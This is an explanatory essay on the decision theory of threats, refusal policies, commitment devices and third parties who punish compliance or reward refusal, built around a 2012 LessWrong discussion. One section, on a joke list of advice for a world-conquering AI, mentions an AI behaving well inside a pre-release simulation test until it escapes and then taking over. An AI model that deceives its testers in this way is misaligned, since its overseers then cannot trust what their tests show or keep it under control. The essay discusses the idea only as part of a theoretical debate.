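# Punishing those who would give in to threats

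## What is a commitment to refuse threats, and why would anyone make one?

In decision theory and game theory, a threat is a commitment to harm someone unless they do what the threatener demands, where carrying out the harm would also leave the threatener worse off. Examples include a kidnapper who demands a ransom and a blackmailer who would rather have money than publish. The usual advice to the target is to refuse. If nobody paid ransoms, kidnappers would gain nothing by demanding them, so a target who can convince kidnappers in advance that no one will pay has some protection.

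Refusing can therefore be a policy rather than a single act. A policy is a rule that settles in advance what an agent (anyone or anything that makes choices) does in each situation. If threats become unprofitable when people refuse them, then anyone who complies helps keep them profitable. Participants in a 2012 exchange on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed decision theory, raised the possibility that someone might attack compliers for this. To judge that idea, we need to understand how refusal works between two parties.

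### The mayor and the crime boss

A crime boss has proof of a newly elected mayor's dark secrets. He can threaten to publish it unless she does him favours, or he can leave her alone. If he threatens her, she can comply or refuse. The numbers are payoffs, which measure how good or bad each outcome is for each of them. A payoff of 0 means the outcome is as good as life without any threat.

| | Mayor complies | Mayor refuses |
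|---|---|---|
| **Boss threatens** | mayor −10, boss 20 | mayor −100, boss −1 |
| **Boss does not threaten** | mayor 0, boss 0 | mayor 0, boss 0 |

The −1 means that publishing gains the boss nothing and leaves him slightly worse off, so he would rather not do it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) singled out threats of this kind, where someone announces an act that he has no incentive to perform, either before the event or after it. By contrast, someone who says he will fight back if attacked may only be reporting what he would want to do anyway.

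A party's best response is the choice with the highest payoff, given the other party's policy. Once the boss has threatened, the mayor's best response is to comply, since −10 beats −100. The boss's best response to a mayor who complies is to threaten (20 beats 0), and his best response to a mayor who refuses is to leave her alone (0 beats −1). An equilibrium is a set of policies from which no party gains by changing its own alone. In one equilibrium of this game, the boss threatens and the mayor complies. In another, the boss never threatens because he expects the mayor to refuse. She gains nothing by switching to compliance in that equilibrium, because the boss's policy is not to threaten her.

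The mayor prefers the second equilibrium, but to reach it she has to be very firm. If the boss thinks she will comply with probability *p*, his average payoff from a threat is 20*p* − (1 − *p*) = 21*p* − 1. This is positive whenever *p* exceeds 1/21, a little under 5%, so he still gains on average by threatening a mayor he expects to refuse nine times out of ten.

Game theorists also have a standard reason to discard her preferred equilibrium. Carrying out her refusal would leave her 90 worse off than giving in, so the boss has no reason to believe she would do it. But the boss's threat fails the same test. If he can decide whether to publish after she has refused, he will keep quiet, because 0 is better than −1. A mayor who foresees this can refuse safely. The table therefore favours the boss by treating his threat as binding but not her refusal.

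Real people carry out costly threats more often than this reasoning predicts. *Credible Threats*, an unfinished draft by Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), studies a game in which the first player can either share money, keeping $7 and leaving $13, or grab $17 and leave $3. After a grab, the second player can accept the $3 or destroy the whole sum. Players who cared only about money would grab and accept. In the draft's model, players can also get angry. A second player who has threatened to punish a grab, and thinks the first player believes him, expects to get $13, and a grab then disappoints him enough that he will give up $3 for revenge. In the experiment, threats sent beforehand changed what players expected, led to more costly punishment, and deterred grabbing. This is some evidence that merely making a threat can commit a person to carrying it out. But giving up a few dollars out of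 spite is a much smaller sacrifice than accepting −100 instead of −10, so the mayor would be unwise to rely on anger to make her do that.

### Commitment, and who gets there first

She needs a commitment, a policy that others can see and that she will not revise even when carrying it out would hurt her. Suppose that hypnotic suggestions are unbreakable. On her first day in office, she livestreams a session in which a hypnotist makes her incapable of giving in to threats. That removes the left-hand column of the table. The boss now chooses between −1 and 0, so he leaves her alone, and she gets 0 instead of −10. Her accepting the risk of −100 was enough to deter him, so that outcome never happens.

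Schelling collected more ordinary examples. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver did not control the alarm and lock, which left a robber little reason to threaten the driver. Time locks protect bank vaults in the same way. He argued that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself, and he illustrated this with a house sale. A buyer to whom the house is worth $20,000 bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000 for it. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, so the seller must accept $16,000 or keep the house. But a commitment is weaker if it is easy to undo, and Schelling noted that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet.

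Threateners can use hypnotists too. Suppose the livestreams work so well that every new mayor plans one. On election night, before the next mayor has had her session, the boss sends her a video in which a hypnotist binds him to threaten her and to publish if she refuses, even if she has a session of her own the next morning. Complying now gives her −10 and refusing gives her −100. The session would only lock in the −100, so she skips it and complies. Similarly, in Schelling's imaginary culture where saying "cross my heart" binds absolutely, the first person to make a firm offer wins. A commitment to refuse has to come before the threatener commits. Once he has committed, being out of town when the messenger arrives with the threat doesn't help.

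The boss in the first story is a conditional threatener, one who threatens only targets he expects to comply, so he won't threaten a mayor he expects to refuse. By election night he has become an unconditional threatener, who makes threats and carries them out whether or not he expects compliance. The mayor then loses 90 by refusing, without deterring him.

The unconditional threat succeeds only if the mayor sees the video in time. Schelling imagined bargainers who commit by letter. Each letter binds its writer when signed but reaches the other party only later, so both can be bound before either reads the other's letter. In the mayor's case, that would mean −100 for her and −1 for him, a much worse outcome for her. People disagree about which commitment prevails when each side can foresee the other's.

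### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

Some decision theorists think a rational agent could commit to refusing threats without external devices such as hypnosis and time locks. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic view, an agent compares the acts open to it now and holds fixed everything those acts cannot cause. A mayor who has already received a threat cannot change the fact that it was sent, so she compares −10 for complying with −100 for refusing, and complies. An agent could instead choose the policy that does best given that others predict it. If the boss predicts well, a policy of complying leads to a threat and −10, while a policy of refusing leads to no threat and 0, so the mayor refuses, even after receiving a threat. Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory are three versions of this idea. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless theory, the agent chooses as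 if it were determining the output of its decision algorithm wherever that algorithm runs. In Wei Dai's updateless theory, the agent chooses a complete map from observations to actions before taking its own observations into account. Functional decision theory, the most recent of the three, treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, which a good predictor has in effect already computed.

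*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) makes the point with a case very close to the mayor's. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret and cost her and the victim $1,000,000 each. Once it is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the victim can stop it. She predicts her victims perfectly and runs the program only on those who will pay. She therefore runs it on agents who follow causal decision theory, because they pay, and never on agents who follow functional decision theory, because they would refuse.

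The argument requires the blackmailer to predict well, but not perfectly. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly takes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time. The refuser then loses $900 on average, while the payer always loses $1,000, so refusing is still better. The break-even error rate is 0.1%. At 0.11%, the refuser loses $1,100 on average and the functional agent pays. (The paper prints 0.011% here, which looks like a slip.) The mayor can tolerate a higher error rate. She loses 10 by complying and 100 from a mistaken threat, so refusing is the better policy as long as fewer than one refuser in ten is threatened anyway.

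A causal decision theorist could reply that the victim should commit beforehand, and causal agents would pay for the chance to do so. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) answers with a case in which the chance comes only after a researcher has copied the source code of an artificial trading agent. The researcher can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if the copied code convinces him that the agent would pay. Before he decides, the agent can rewrite itself so that it never pays. A causal agent declines because the researcher is studying the old code, which no change made now can affect. A policy-choosing agent makes the change because it reasons that the researcher will find the old code reaching the same conclusion it reaches now.

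*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) likens modelling another agent's decision function to judging them by their reputation. This makes the argument less exotic, since nobody reads a mayor's source code, but reputations are imprecise. On these payoffs, the crime boss threatens a mayor who complies one time in ten and spares one who complies one time in thirty, so he would have to be able to tell the two apart.

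The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to the idea that refusing could be a rational *decision*. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she foresaw that the player would leave behind a visible $1,000. Schwarz accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that a rational player would bind herself in advance to leave the $1,000, but he argues that when the time came she would be blindly carrying out a plan, not deciding anything. On this view, the hypnotised mayor refuses but does not choose to, and a mayor who never bound herself has no good reason to refuse once the threat is real. This is a serious objection to functional decision theory as an account of rational choice. It weakens the case for being a refuser much less, since a causal decision theorist can agree that a mayor is better off if the boss expects her to refuse.

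The case for refusing depends on the boss acting on his prediction. If he would threaten anyway, policy reasoning also favours paying the 10, unless the mayor's policy influences whether people become unconditional threateners.

### Telling a threat from an offer

A policy of refusing threats only helps someone who can recognise a threat. In a variant of the mayor's story, a newspaper is about to publish her secrets, and the boss, who has influence there, offers to stop it in return for favours. She again faces −10 if she agrees and −100 if she does not. But she would have had −100 without his proposal, so he is now offering her a gain of 90, which she would forgo if her hypnotist had told her to refuse every choice with these payoffs. The two cases differ in their baseline, the outcome against which one judges whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. In the original table, the baseline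 was the row of zeros.

People often disagree about the baseline. A child is drowning in a pond, and a passer-by says he will pull the child out for $1,000. Compared with what would have happened if he had stayed at home, this is an offer. Most people will still call it extortion, because they compare it with what he ought to do, which is to save the child for nothing. When firefighters go on strike, city hall and the union each accuse the other of endangering the public. City hall can use the service residents normally get as its baseline, while the union can use the pay and conditions it thinks its members are owed, so each sees the other as making a threat.

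One could set the baseline as what the other party would have done had he believed that incentives had no effect on his target. A passer-by who would then have saved the child anyway is making a threat, while one who would have walked on is proposing a trade. But this test favours the callous, because a person who really would let children drown can call his demand an offer, which gives people a reason to become like him. Another test is whether one wants to receive more proposals of the same kind. Paying a blackmailer encourages him to look for more damaging secrets, while paying a grocer encourages him to stock more food. This test probably comes closest to why people refuse threats at all, but it is nearly circular as a definition, since it labels as threats the proposals one has already decided it would be better to discourage.

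Ordinary bargaining has the same problem. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), a paper on why an artificial general intelligence might rewrite its own goals, describes two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An opponent who insists on at least $80 seems close to a blackmailer, while one who insists on $50 seems reasonable. Nobody feels threatened by a barista who withholds a latte until the customer pays $3.95. Yet all three withhold something the other party wants until they get their price. Two agents who each insist on $80 get nothing, and so do two who each treat the other's demand for $50 as a threat and refuse it on principle.

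## What was the original argument about attacking those who would give in?

The idea of attacking people who would give in to threats came out of a discussion of a joke. In *The Evil AI Overlord List*, Armstrong (2012) gave mock advice to an artificial intelligence that wants to rule the world, in the style of an older web list of rules for fictional villains. Readers added their own rules in the comments. In his, James Miller warned the AI that it might be living in a computer simulation, and that the humans running the simulation might destroy it if it tried to destroy humanity.

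An AI that took this seriously might spare humanity in the real world too, in case the real world was a simulation. Humans could then protect themselves by building such simulations, or by committing to build them. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that this was attempted blackmail, and said he expected his timeless decision theory to lead to an equilibrium without blackmail. If AIs ignored the possibility that they were in a simulation, even when humans built such simulations, humans would have no reason to build them.

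### What Yudkowsky meant by blackmail

Yudkowsky also explained why this counts as blackmail. A blackmailer spends resources to get a response from the target, and that response leaves the target no better off than in the "null outcome", where the blackmailer spends nothing. The crime boss fits this definition because the mayor gets −10 if she complies and would have had 0 in the null outcome. A barista who withholds a latte until the customer pays does not, because the customer would rather buy the latte than have no café to go to.

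Schelling singled out threats that would leave the threatener worse off if carried out. Yudkowsky's definition is about why the blackmailer goes to any trouble at all, and the rest of the exchange depended on this point. If the blackmailer does so only to get a response, a target who never responds removes that reason.

Some people have other reasons. DanielLC, another commenter, read Miller's rule as describing a test in which people who build an AI watch what it does in a simulation to find out whether it is friendly before they release it. A commenter called tim doubted that this would work, since an AI that cannot recognise a simulation cannot recognise the real world either, and one that can recognise a simulation will behave well until it gets out. DanielLC replied that the AI might be able to tell the difference with some effort, and would be wise to try before taking over the world.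 Even if the test is a poor one, though, the AI's builders want information, so they would also run it on an AI that ignored the possibility of being in a simulation, and would probably be more eager to do so.

### Blackmailers who ignore refusal

Psy-Kosh, another participant, thought that a blackmailer could use Yudkowsky's reasoning against his victims. If a blackmailer spares people who would ignore him, he gives everyone a motive to become like them. So he should decide to blackmail people whatever their policy is. His victims would then see that they had nothing to gain by ignoring him.

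Yudkowsky answered that only a silly victim would reason like this, and that the side that does nothing has the advantage, because the blackmailer can't make it respond. Psy-Kosh replied that the blackmailer is "doing nothing" in the same sense, since the victim can't make him stop. If both sides reason this way, the world fills with blackmailers threatening people who ignore them, and everyone loses. Psy-Kosh agreed that a world without blackmail seemed like the right answer, but couldn't see how timeless decision theory would lead to it.

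Yudkowsky's earlier work gave Psy-Kosh some reason for doubt. *The Blackmail Equation* (Armstrong, 2010) described a model that Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop, in which the blackmailer wins. A baron can reveal his affair with a countess or keep silent. Revealing it costs each of them 100. She can pay him 10 or refuse. He has four tactics, and for each one he works out what she would do if she knew he had adopted it.

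| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she does not pay | Her best response | Payoffs (baron, countess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | silent | reveals | pay | 10, −10 |
| Not-a-word | silent | silent | do not pay | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | reveals | reveals | do not pay | −100, −100 |
| Anti-blackmail | reveals | silent | do not pay | 0, 0 |

He chooses blackmail because it gives him the highest payoff. But the model gets this result by assuming that the countess treats his tactic as fixed, while he does not treat her decision as fixed. *The Blackmail Equation* makes clear that two people cannot both be in his position towards each other. Psy-Kosh was in effect asking why the refuser, and not the blackmailer, should be in that position.

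Yudkowsky responded by describing orders of blackmail. In the mayor's case, the boss makes an order-0 threat when he threatens her in the hope that she will comply. If he knows that she refuses such threats and decides to disregard this, he makes an order-1 threat. She can refuse those as well, he can decide to disregard that too, and so on. Yudkowsky continued the series through the ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. The first infinite ordinal, omega, comes after every finite number, so an order-omega blackmailer disregards her refusals at every finite order. Yudkowsky wrote that wise agents ignore him too, along with blackmailers of every higher order. If there were an order at which the mayor would comply, the boss could go straight to it.

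This infinite ladder amounts to a short rule for the mayor, which is to refuse no matter what the boss has committed to. Unfortunately, the boss can adopt an equally short rule and threaten no matter what the mayor has committed to. If both do this, he gets −1 and she gets −100.

Yudkowsky thought blackmailers would end up there only if they had wrongly expected their victims to comply. In the same thread, tim supported him by arguing that making a threat takes time, if nothing else, so someone who threatens a committed refuser keeps wasting effort, and a blackmailer who inspects his target first won't bother. Psy-Kosh answered this too, saying that someone might turn himself into a blackmailer who never stops precisely so that nobody would see any point in becoming a refuser.

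Psy-Kosh had the stronger argument here. The argument about costs begins with a mayor who has already decided to refuse. If it began with a boss who had already decided to threaten, then by the same reasoning the mayor should comply. Each would be equally wrong to expect the other to give way. Yudkowsky put "already" in quotation marks when he wrote that the victim has already decided, so he probably did not mean earlier in time. Commenters on *The Blackmail Equation* had argued about the same thing. One held that whoever commits first wins, and another replied that an agent's source code settles its policy from the start, so nobody is first. That may be right about programs that can read each other's code, but it applies to the boss's code as much as to the mayor's. Yudkowsky asserted that doing nothing has the advantage, but offered no formal model in which it does.

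He did have a point that nobody would choose to become a blackmailer who never stops unless they expected to gain from it. Such blackmailers gain only if some people comply with them.

### Nesov's challenge

Vladimir Nesov then questioned what Yudkowsky was assuming about blackmailers. The case for ignoring all blackmail relies on blackmailers giving up when they expect people to ignore them, but some blackmailers might not. If lots of "stupid" blackmailers threatened everyone all day, even though no victim ever gave in, would it still be a good idea to ignore them?

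These are unconditional threateners, like the boss on election night, and refusing them deters nobody. Nesov asked whether such blackmailers were any different from unusually unfair laws of physics, or from "sadistic Lords of the Matrix" who had set up the world to hurt people. People don't refuse on principle to take shelter from rain, and if the boss's threats depend no more on her policy than the weather does, it is hard to see why she should treat the threats differently.

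Nesov suspected that there was no fundamental difference, but he saw a way to defend refusing. An agent might choose one policy for all the worlds it could find itself in, and accept losses in the bad worlds for the sake of the others. The mayor can reason like this before she knows what sort of boss she will face, as long as few refusers get threatened anyway. But she must know that there are better worlds to protect, and that giving in here would do harm in them. If she has good evidence that she is in a bad world, she can keep to the policy only by interpreting that evidence in a very strange way. Nesov also pointed out that the policy doesn't help her in the bad world itself.

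Nesov also attacked Yudkowsky's definition of blackmail, which compared outcomes with a status quo in which the blackmailer does nothing and spends nothing. Nesov thought that the parties' decisions could determine the status quo. If the boss has always threatened every mayor, and has made sure everyone knows it, the mayor should expect a threat by default. His willingness to accept favours instead then looks like an offer, as it did when the newspaper was about to publish. Yudkowsky can reply that the null outcome is still the one in which the boss leaves her alone, but he then needs a reason to prefer that baseline to the one the boss has worked to establish.

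Nesov had a similar complaint about "expending resources". The timing of spending and returns seems irrelevant, so someone has only really spent resources if he ends up with a net loss. A boss who spends a week digging up secrets and gets favours worth more than the week has made an investment. On this reading, whether something counts as blackmail depends on whether it works, so the target can't use the definition to decide whether to give in. This objection is weaker than the one about the status quo, because Yudkowsky's definition also requires that the target end up no better off than in the null outcome, and the mayor is worse off at −10 than at 0 whether or not the boss gets back what he spent.

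Nesov concluded that there was probably no simple rule, and that an agent should compare the consequences of its possible actions, including how others will take those actions into account. "No blackmail" might be a correct prediction about how smart agents will behave towards each other without being a good rule for making decisions.

### Stupid blackmailers and stupid anti-blackmailers

Yudkowsky replied that blackmailers exist because they expect a response. He asked why Nesov's stupid blackmailers would exist any more than "stupid anti-blackmailers", who "go around attacking anyone who would give into blackmail if a blackmailer showed up".

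The idea of punishing compliance comes from that question. A plainer name for the attackers is "compliance punishers", third parties who harm those who comply, or would comply, with someone else's threat. In Yudkowsky's version, they attack people for what they *would* do, so a mayor who is disposed to give in could become a victim even in a town with no crime boss.

He left the argument as a question. Written out in full, with the steps it needs to answer Nesov, it goes roughly like this:

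1. If there are people who threaten everyone regardless of whether anyone complies, then either someone expected this to pay, because some targets would comply, or they exist for some other reason.
2. If someone expected it to pay, targets can remove that reason by making it plain that they refuse all threats.
3. If they exist for some other reason, the profits of blackmail do nothing to explain them, and there is no more reason to expect them than to expect people who attack anyone who would comply.
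4. Unconditional threateners make it costly to be a refuser, and compliance punishers make it costly to be a complier.
5. So the bare possibility of unconditional threateners is no better a reason to comply than the bare possibility of compliance punishers is to refuse.

**Conclusion:** a target should not give up refusing just because unconditional threateners might exist.

In this parity argument, Yudkowsky compared a possibility that people take seriously with one that they find absurd, and challenged them to say why the first deserves more weight. He was not proposing that anyone attack people who would give in. He called the attackers stupid, and the comparison only works if the reader agrees that it would be odd to plan one's life around them. *The Blackmail Equation* had already listed "anti-blackmail" among the baron's tactics, but there it meant that the baron would reveal the affair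 if the countess paid him. This earned him 0, the same as keeping quiet, so he had no reason to do it.

Yudkowsky also did not prove that there are no unconditional threateners. He asked why they would exist *any more than* compliance punishers, so both could still be common. Nesov had asked what to do if the world were full of stupid blackmailers, and Yudkowsky answered by asking why it would be. This is a fair response to someone worried about a mere possibility, but it doesn't help a mayor who has already met three such blackmailers and has never heard of anyone attacking people who give in.

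A parity argument fails if someone can give a reason for one side but not the other, as another disagreement in the comments under Armstrong's list shows. A commenter called nigerweiss compared Miller's simulation to one whose ruler destroys any AI that doesn't devote all its resources to making cheesecakes. On this view, an AI has no more reason to worry about Miller's simulators than about that ruler. DanielLC answered that testing an AI before release is common sense, but nobody has an obvious reason to destroy one for neglecting cheesecake.

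There may be such a reason for unconditional threateners, because people make mistakes. Someone who wrongly believes that his victims will give in may irrevocably commit himself to threatening them. Yudkowsky allowed for this when he asked why stupid blackmailers would exist "if not for a belief that somebody would give in". But the belief only has to be common, and it needn't be true of the mayor.

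Often somebody does profit from making threats even though some targets refuse. A boss who cannot tell one mayor from another gains by threatening all of them if more than one in 21 complies. He is as insensitive to the refusers' policy as Nesov's stupid blackmailers, yet he makes money. He is in business because other mayors comply, and no single mayor can change that by refusing. So the second premise holds if targets refuse together or if threateners can tell who will refuse, but it fails for a lone refuser whom the boss cannot pick out. Yudkowsky's rhetorical question therefore does not settle whether the two kinds of punisher are equally likely, which depends on facts about the world.

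A commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* had suggested that the countess give in only to blackmailers who would threaten even a committed refuser and whom nobody had deliberately made that way. She would treat them like bad weather and pay, without giving anyone a motive to make himself that way. But she would have to know their histories, and a crime boss who had used a hypnotist to become such a blackmailer would claim that he was born like this.

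### Minds that want retribution

A commenter called TheDude thought blackmail was the wrong word for Nesov's case. He described a mind that seeks justice through retribution, attacking people for what they have done without considering whether the attack might change anyone's behaviour. Blackmailers of every order on Yudkowsky's ladder, by contrast, want a response.

TheDude also explained where such minds could come from. A creature that hits back at those who wrong it often changes how others treat it, which helps it survive. "If someone does that, I will hit them" is also an easy rule for evolution to encode. But once the desire for retribution has evolved, it is a preference like any other, and it persists even where it has no effect on behaviour. TheDude's example was that most people would want to see a man punished for a horrific crime even if he had been prevented from ever hurting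 anyone again.

He accepted that there might also be minds that punish people for giving in to retribution seekers, but he doubted the two groups would completely cancel each other out. Returning to the AI in Miller's joke, he suggested that even an AI indifferent to humans might keep them alive, using few resources, if it expected to meet minds that would avenge them.

Yudkowsky agreed that this was a different case, since "it doesn't originate in any expectation of behavior modification". The concession is larger than it looks, because it also applies to a crime boss who enjoys ruining people who defy him. Suppose publishing the mayor's secrets is worth 5 to him instead of −1. He now gets 20 from threatening a mayor who complies, 5 from threatening one who refuses, and 0 from leaving her alone. He will threaten her either way, so the mayor's best policy is to comply. He is no longer making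 a threat in Schelling's sense, but the mayor still gets −10 if she complies and −100 if she refuses.

It is also not obvious that retribution falls entirely outside the argument. On TheDude's account, creatures evolved a taste for revenge because it changed how others behaved. No creature had to expect this effect, but natural selection favoured avengers for much the same reason that a calculating boss would visit a hypnotist. The taste for revenge might never have spread if everyone's ancestors had ignored retribution, though that doesn't help anyone who meets an avenger today.

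The same concession applies to people who punish compliance. Someone who attacks people out of contempt for their giving in need not expect the attack to change anything, and he has as much reason to exist as any other avenger.

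## Is punishing compliance the same as rewarding refusal?

A compliance punisher makes it worse to give in to a threat. A refusal rewarder is a third party who makes it better to refuse, by paying or compensating people who do. If the two have the same effect, a generous fund could use payments to achieve anything Yudkowsky's attackers could achieve by violence.

Economists usually start from the view that rewards and punishments of the same size have the same effect. *Carrots vs. Sticks* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2017) gives the example of a task that costs someone $99 worth of effort. He will do it if he gets $100 for doing it or loses $100 for not doing it.

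The same goes for the mayor once the boss has threatened her. Her payoff is −10 if she complies and −100 if she refuses, so a fine for complying or a reward for refusing has to exceed 90 to change her mind. ("Fine" here means any harm that a compliance punisher does, such as throwing a brick through her window.) A fine of 95 lowers her payoff for complying to −105, and a reward of 95 raises her payoff for refusing to −5, so she refuses in either case.

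A fine and a reward of the same size still give the mayor the same incentive to refuse when the third party makes mistakes. Suppose it mistakes one in ten refusers for compliers and one in ten compliers for refusers. With a fine of 120, the mayor averages −112 by refusing and −118 by complying. With a reward of 120, she averages 8 by refusing and 2 by complying. Refusing is better by 6 in both cases, though she is 120 better off with the reward than with the fine. Either one now has to exceed 112.5 to work.

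### Who ends up paying

Against an unconditional threatener, like the boss on election night, the mayor faces these payoffs:

| Third party | If she complies | If she refuses | Her choice | Cost to the third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | −100 | complies | none |
| Fine of 50 | −60 | −100 | complies | the trouble of attacking her |
| Reward of 50 | −10 | −50 | complies | 0 |
| Fine of 95 | −105 | −100 | refuses | 0 |
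| Reward of 95 | −10 | −5 | refuses | 95 |

A fine or a reward of 95 gets her to refuse. With the fine, she ends up at −100, and the punisher pays nothing because she believed him. With the reward, she ends up at −5, which is better than she could have done with no third party around, and the rewarder pays 95. A fine or reward of 50 is too small to change her choice. The reward then leaves her at −10, where she would have been anyway, but the fine adds to her losses and leaves her at −60.

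The difference disappears if the boss threatens only mayors he expects to comply. With a fine or a reward of 95, he sees that the mayor would refuse and leaves her alone, so she gets 0 and nobody pays anything. If the amount is only 50, he threatens her and she complies, so she again ends up with −60 under the fine or −10 under the reward. Punishing compliance and rewarding refusal therefore have the same result if the amount is large enough and the threatener responds to what he expects the target to do.

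Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov (2020), in *Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions*, go further and deny that rewards and penalties have the same effect on behaviour. In their model of law enforcement, the effects differ when people can stay out of the regulated activity and the enforcer makes mistakes. The difference in the mayor's case is simpler. She makes the same choice under the fine of 95 as under the reward of 95, but her payoff is 95 lower under the fine.

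This matters most when the third party doesn't care about the mayor. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2009), in *Carrots versus sticks*, argued that punishments are more dangerous than rewards when the people using them are not benevolent, because punishments can do more harm than good. Someone who rewards refusal has to value the mayor's refusal at more than 90 before he will pay for it, while someone who punishes compliance can make her lose 90 for something worth 1 to him.

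### What it costs to threaten and to promise

A compliance punisher threatens the mayor, and a refusal rewarder makes her a promise. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) observed that a promise costs its maker something when it works, and a threat when it fails. The two rows for 95 in the table fit this rule. But a promise to reward refusal is unusual because it costs 95 only if it persuades the mayor without deterring the boss. If the boss is deterred, he makes no threat and the rewarder keeps his money.

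Someone who threatens more than he needs to usually wastes nothing, because he doesn't have to carry out a threat that works, whereas someone who promises more than he needs to wastes the excess. In Schelling's example, a man threatens to set off a grenade when tear gas would have been enough, but the other person gives way, so he never sets it off. A compliance punisher who doesn't know how bad the mayor's secrets are can therefore threaten her with a loss of 1,000 to be safe. A rewarder who offers 1,000 for the same reason may have to pay it for a refusal he could have had for 91.

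Oversized threats do hurt the person making them if some of them fail. Suppose a compliance punisher gains 1 whenever a mayor refuses and loses 20 whenever he attacks one. His only weapon does 1,000 worth of harm to a mayor, and one mayor in ten complies anyway, perhaps because she has never heard of him. If he attacks every complier, his average result per mayor is 0.9 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, which is worse than making no threats. Schelling's remedy is to threaten a *chance* of the harm. A 10% chance of losing 1,000 is an average loss of 100, which is still enough to make the other mayors refuse. The punisher now attacks only one complier in ten, and his average result rises to 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.7.

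Schelling also considered threats that go off by accident, like a watchdog that bites people who aren't trespassing. A compliance punisher who misreads the situation may fine a mayor who refused, on top of the −100 she suffers from the boss. A refusal rewarder who makes the opposite mistake pays a mayor who gave in.

The rewarder and the punisher both need the mayor to believe them. After she has refused, the rewarder can save 95 by breaking his word, and after she has complied, the punisher can avoid the trouble of attacking her. If the punisher keeps the fine, he also has a motive to accuse refusers of complying. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, a LessWrong post, draws a point about reputation from that book. Keeping four promises gives others a reason to trust the fifth, but someone whose four threats all succeeded has never carried one out, so nobody has learned whether he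 would. This gives rewarders an advantage over punishers, but only while bosses keep making threats, because a rewarder who deters every boss never pays anyone and so has no record to point to either.

A punisher can also threaten many people with the means to punish only one. *Carrots, sticks, and the multiplication effect* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2010) describes a dictator who enslaves seven billion people with one bullet. He gives each person in turn a choice between slavery and being shot. Everyone chooses slavery, so he still has the bullet for the next person. This works only if people know the order in which he will come to them and can't organise to resist him together. The paper argues that rewards lack this advantage because each success uses one up. But a reward for refusing threats can have it. If the boss leaves the first mayor alone because a rewarder has 95 in the bank,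 the 95 is unspent and can protect the second mayor too. The boss can defeat this by threatening both on the same night, since the rewarder can afford to pay only one of them.

The cheaper method also depends on how many people already refuse. If a punishment and a reward cost the same to carry out, rewards are cheaper when fewer than half of all targets refuse, and punishments are cheaper when more than half do. This is awkward for rewarders, because their bill grows as more people refuse. Suppose the boss can't tell a hundred mayors apart. With rewards of 95 on offer, 94 of them refuse, and the other six comply because their secrets are much worse. The boss still makes money by threatening all of them, since he needs only one in 21 to comply. The rewarder pays out 8,930, while a punisher would have had to punish only six people. If two more mayors start refusing, the boss gives up and the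 rewarder pays nothing. The rewarder therefore needs enough money to cover the bill at its largest, just before the threats stop.

### Funds and bets that targets set up themselves

Targets can arrange their own rewards for refusing. In *Blackmail, continued*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant suggested that agents who follow updateless decision theory could set up a fund against blackmail and make their membership obvious.

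Suppose twenty mayors each pay 5 into a fund, which gives 95 to any member who refuses a threat. Counting the 5 she has already paid, a threatened member gets −10 if she refuses and −15 if she complies, so even a causal decision theorist would refuse. The fund serves the same purpose as the hypnotist. If the boss foresees this, he makes no threats and the members can have their money back. If he threatens all twenty anyway, the fund can give them only 5 each, and they are better off complying. The members can therefore insure each other only against occasional threats.

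Other participants doubted that the fund would help a small minority whom blackmailers couldn't tell apart from everyone else. Even if blackmailers could identify the members, one who spared them would have to make everyone else understand why. Otherwise, people outside the fund might conclude that he would spare them too if they refused.

A target can also set up her own fine, as Schelling's house buyer did with his bet. If the mayor bets 95 that she won't comply, she faces the same payoffs as with a compliance punisher. But she bets because she expects this to deter the boss. She can decline to bet if she thinks he will threaten her regardless, whereas she doesn't get to choose whether there is a compliance punisher.

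### Punishing people for what they would do

Yudkowsky's attackers didn't wait for anyone to give in, so they could leave a mayor at −95 even in a town with no crime boss. An ordinary reward for refusing can't affect that mayor, because no one has threatened her.

A rewarder could instead pay everyone who *would* refuse. That would give people in safe towns a reason to become refusers, but he would have to keep paying all of them for as long as they remained refusers, so success would no longer be free. The punisher's costs shrink as people become refusers.

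Equal fines and rewards also have different effects on a mayor who is choosing a policy. Suppose the boss always threatens compliers and sometimes threatens a refuser by mistake. Without fines or rewards, refusing is the better policy for her as long as the boss's error rate is below 10%. A fine of 50 for complying raises this limit to 60%, because a complier now loses 60 every time, while a refuser loses 100 only when the boss makes a mistake. A reward of 50 for refusing a threat raises the limit only to 20%, because it halves a refuser's loss when she is threatened but gives her nothing the rest of the time. To match the fine, a rewarder would have to pay refusers 50 even when nobody has threatened them.

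So a fine of 50, which was too small to change the mayor's mind after a threat, can still persuade her to adopt a policy of refusing before any threat is made. This is a point in favour of punishing compliance, but it holds only if the punisher can tell that the mayor would comply before she has done so, and if she can stick to her policy when the threat arrives.

### Staged threats and hidden payments

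A reward for refusal gives people a reason to stage threats. The mayor and the boss could agree that he will send her a frightening letter, she will refuse, and he will publish some secret that hurts nobody. They would then split the 95.

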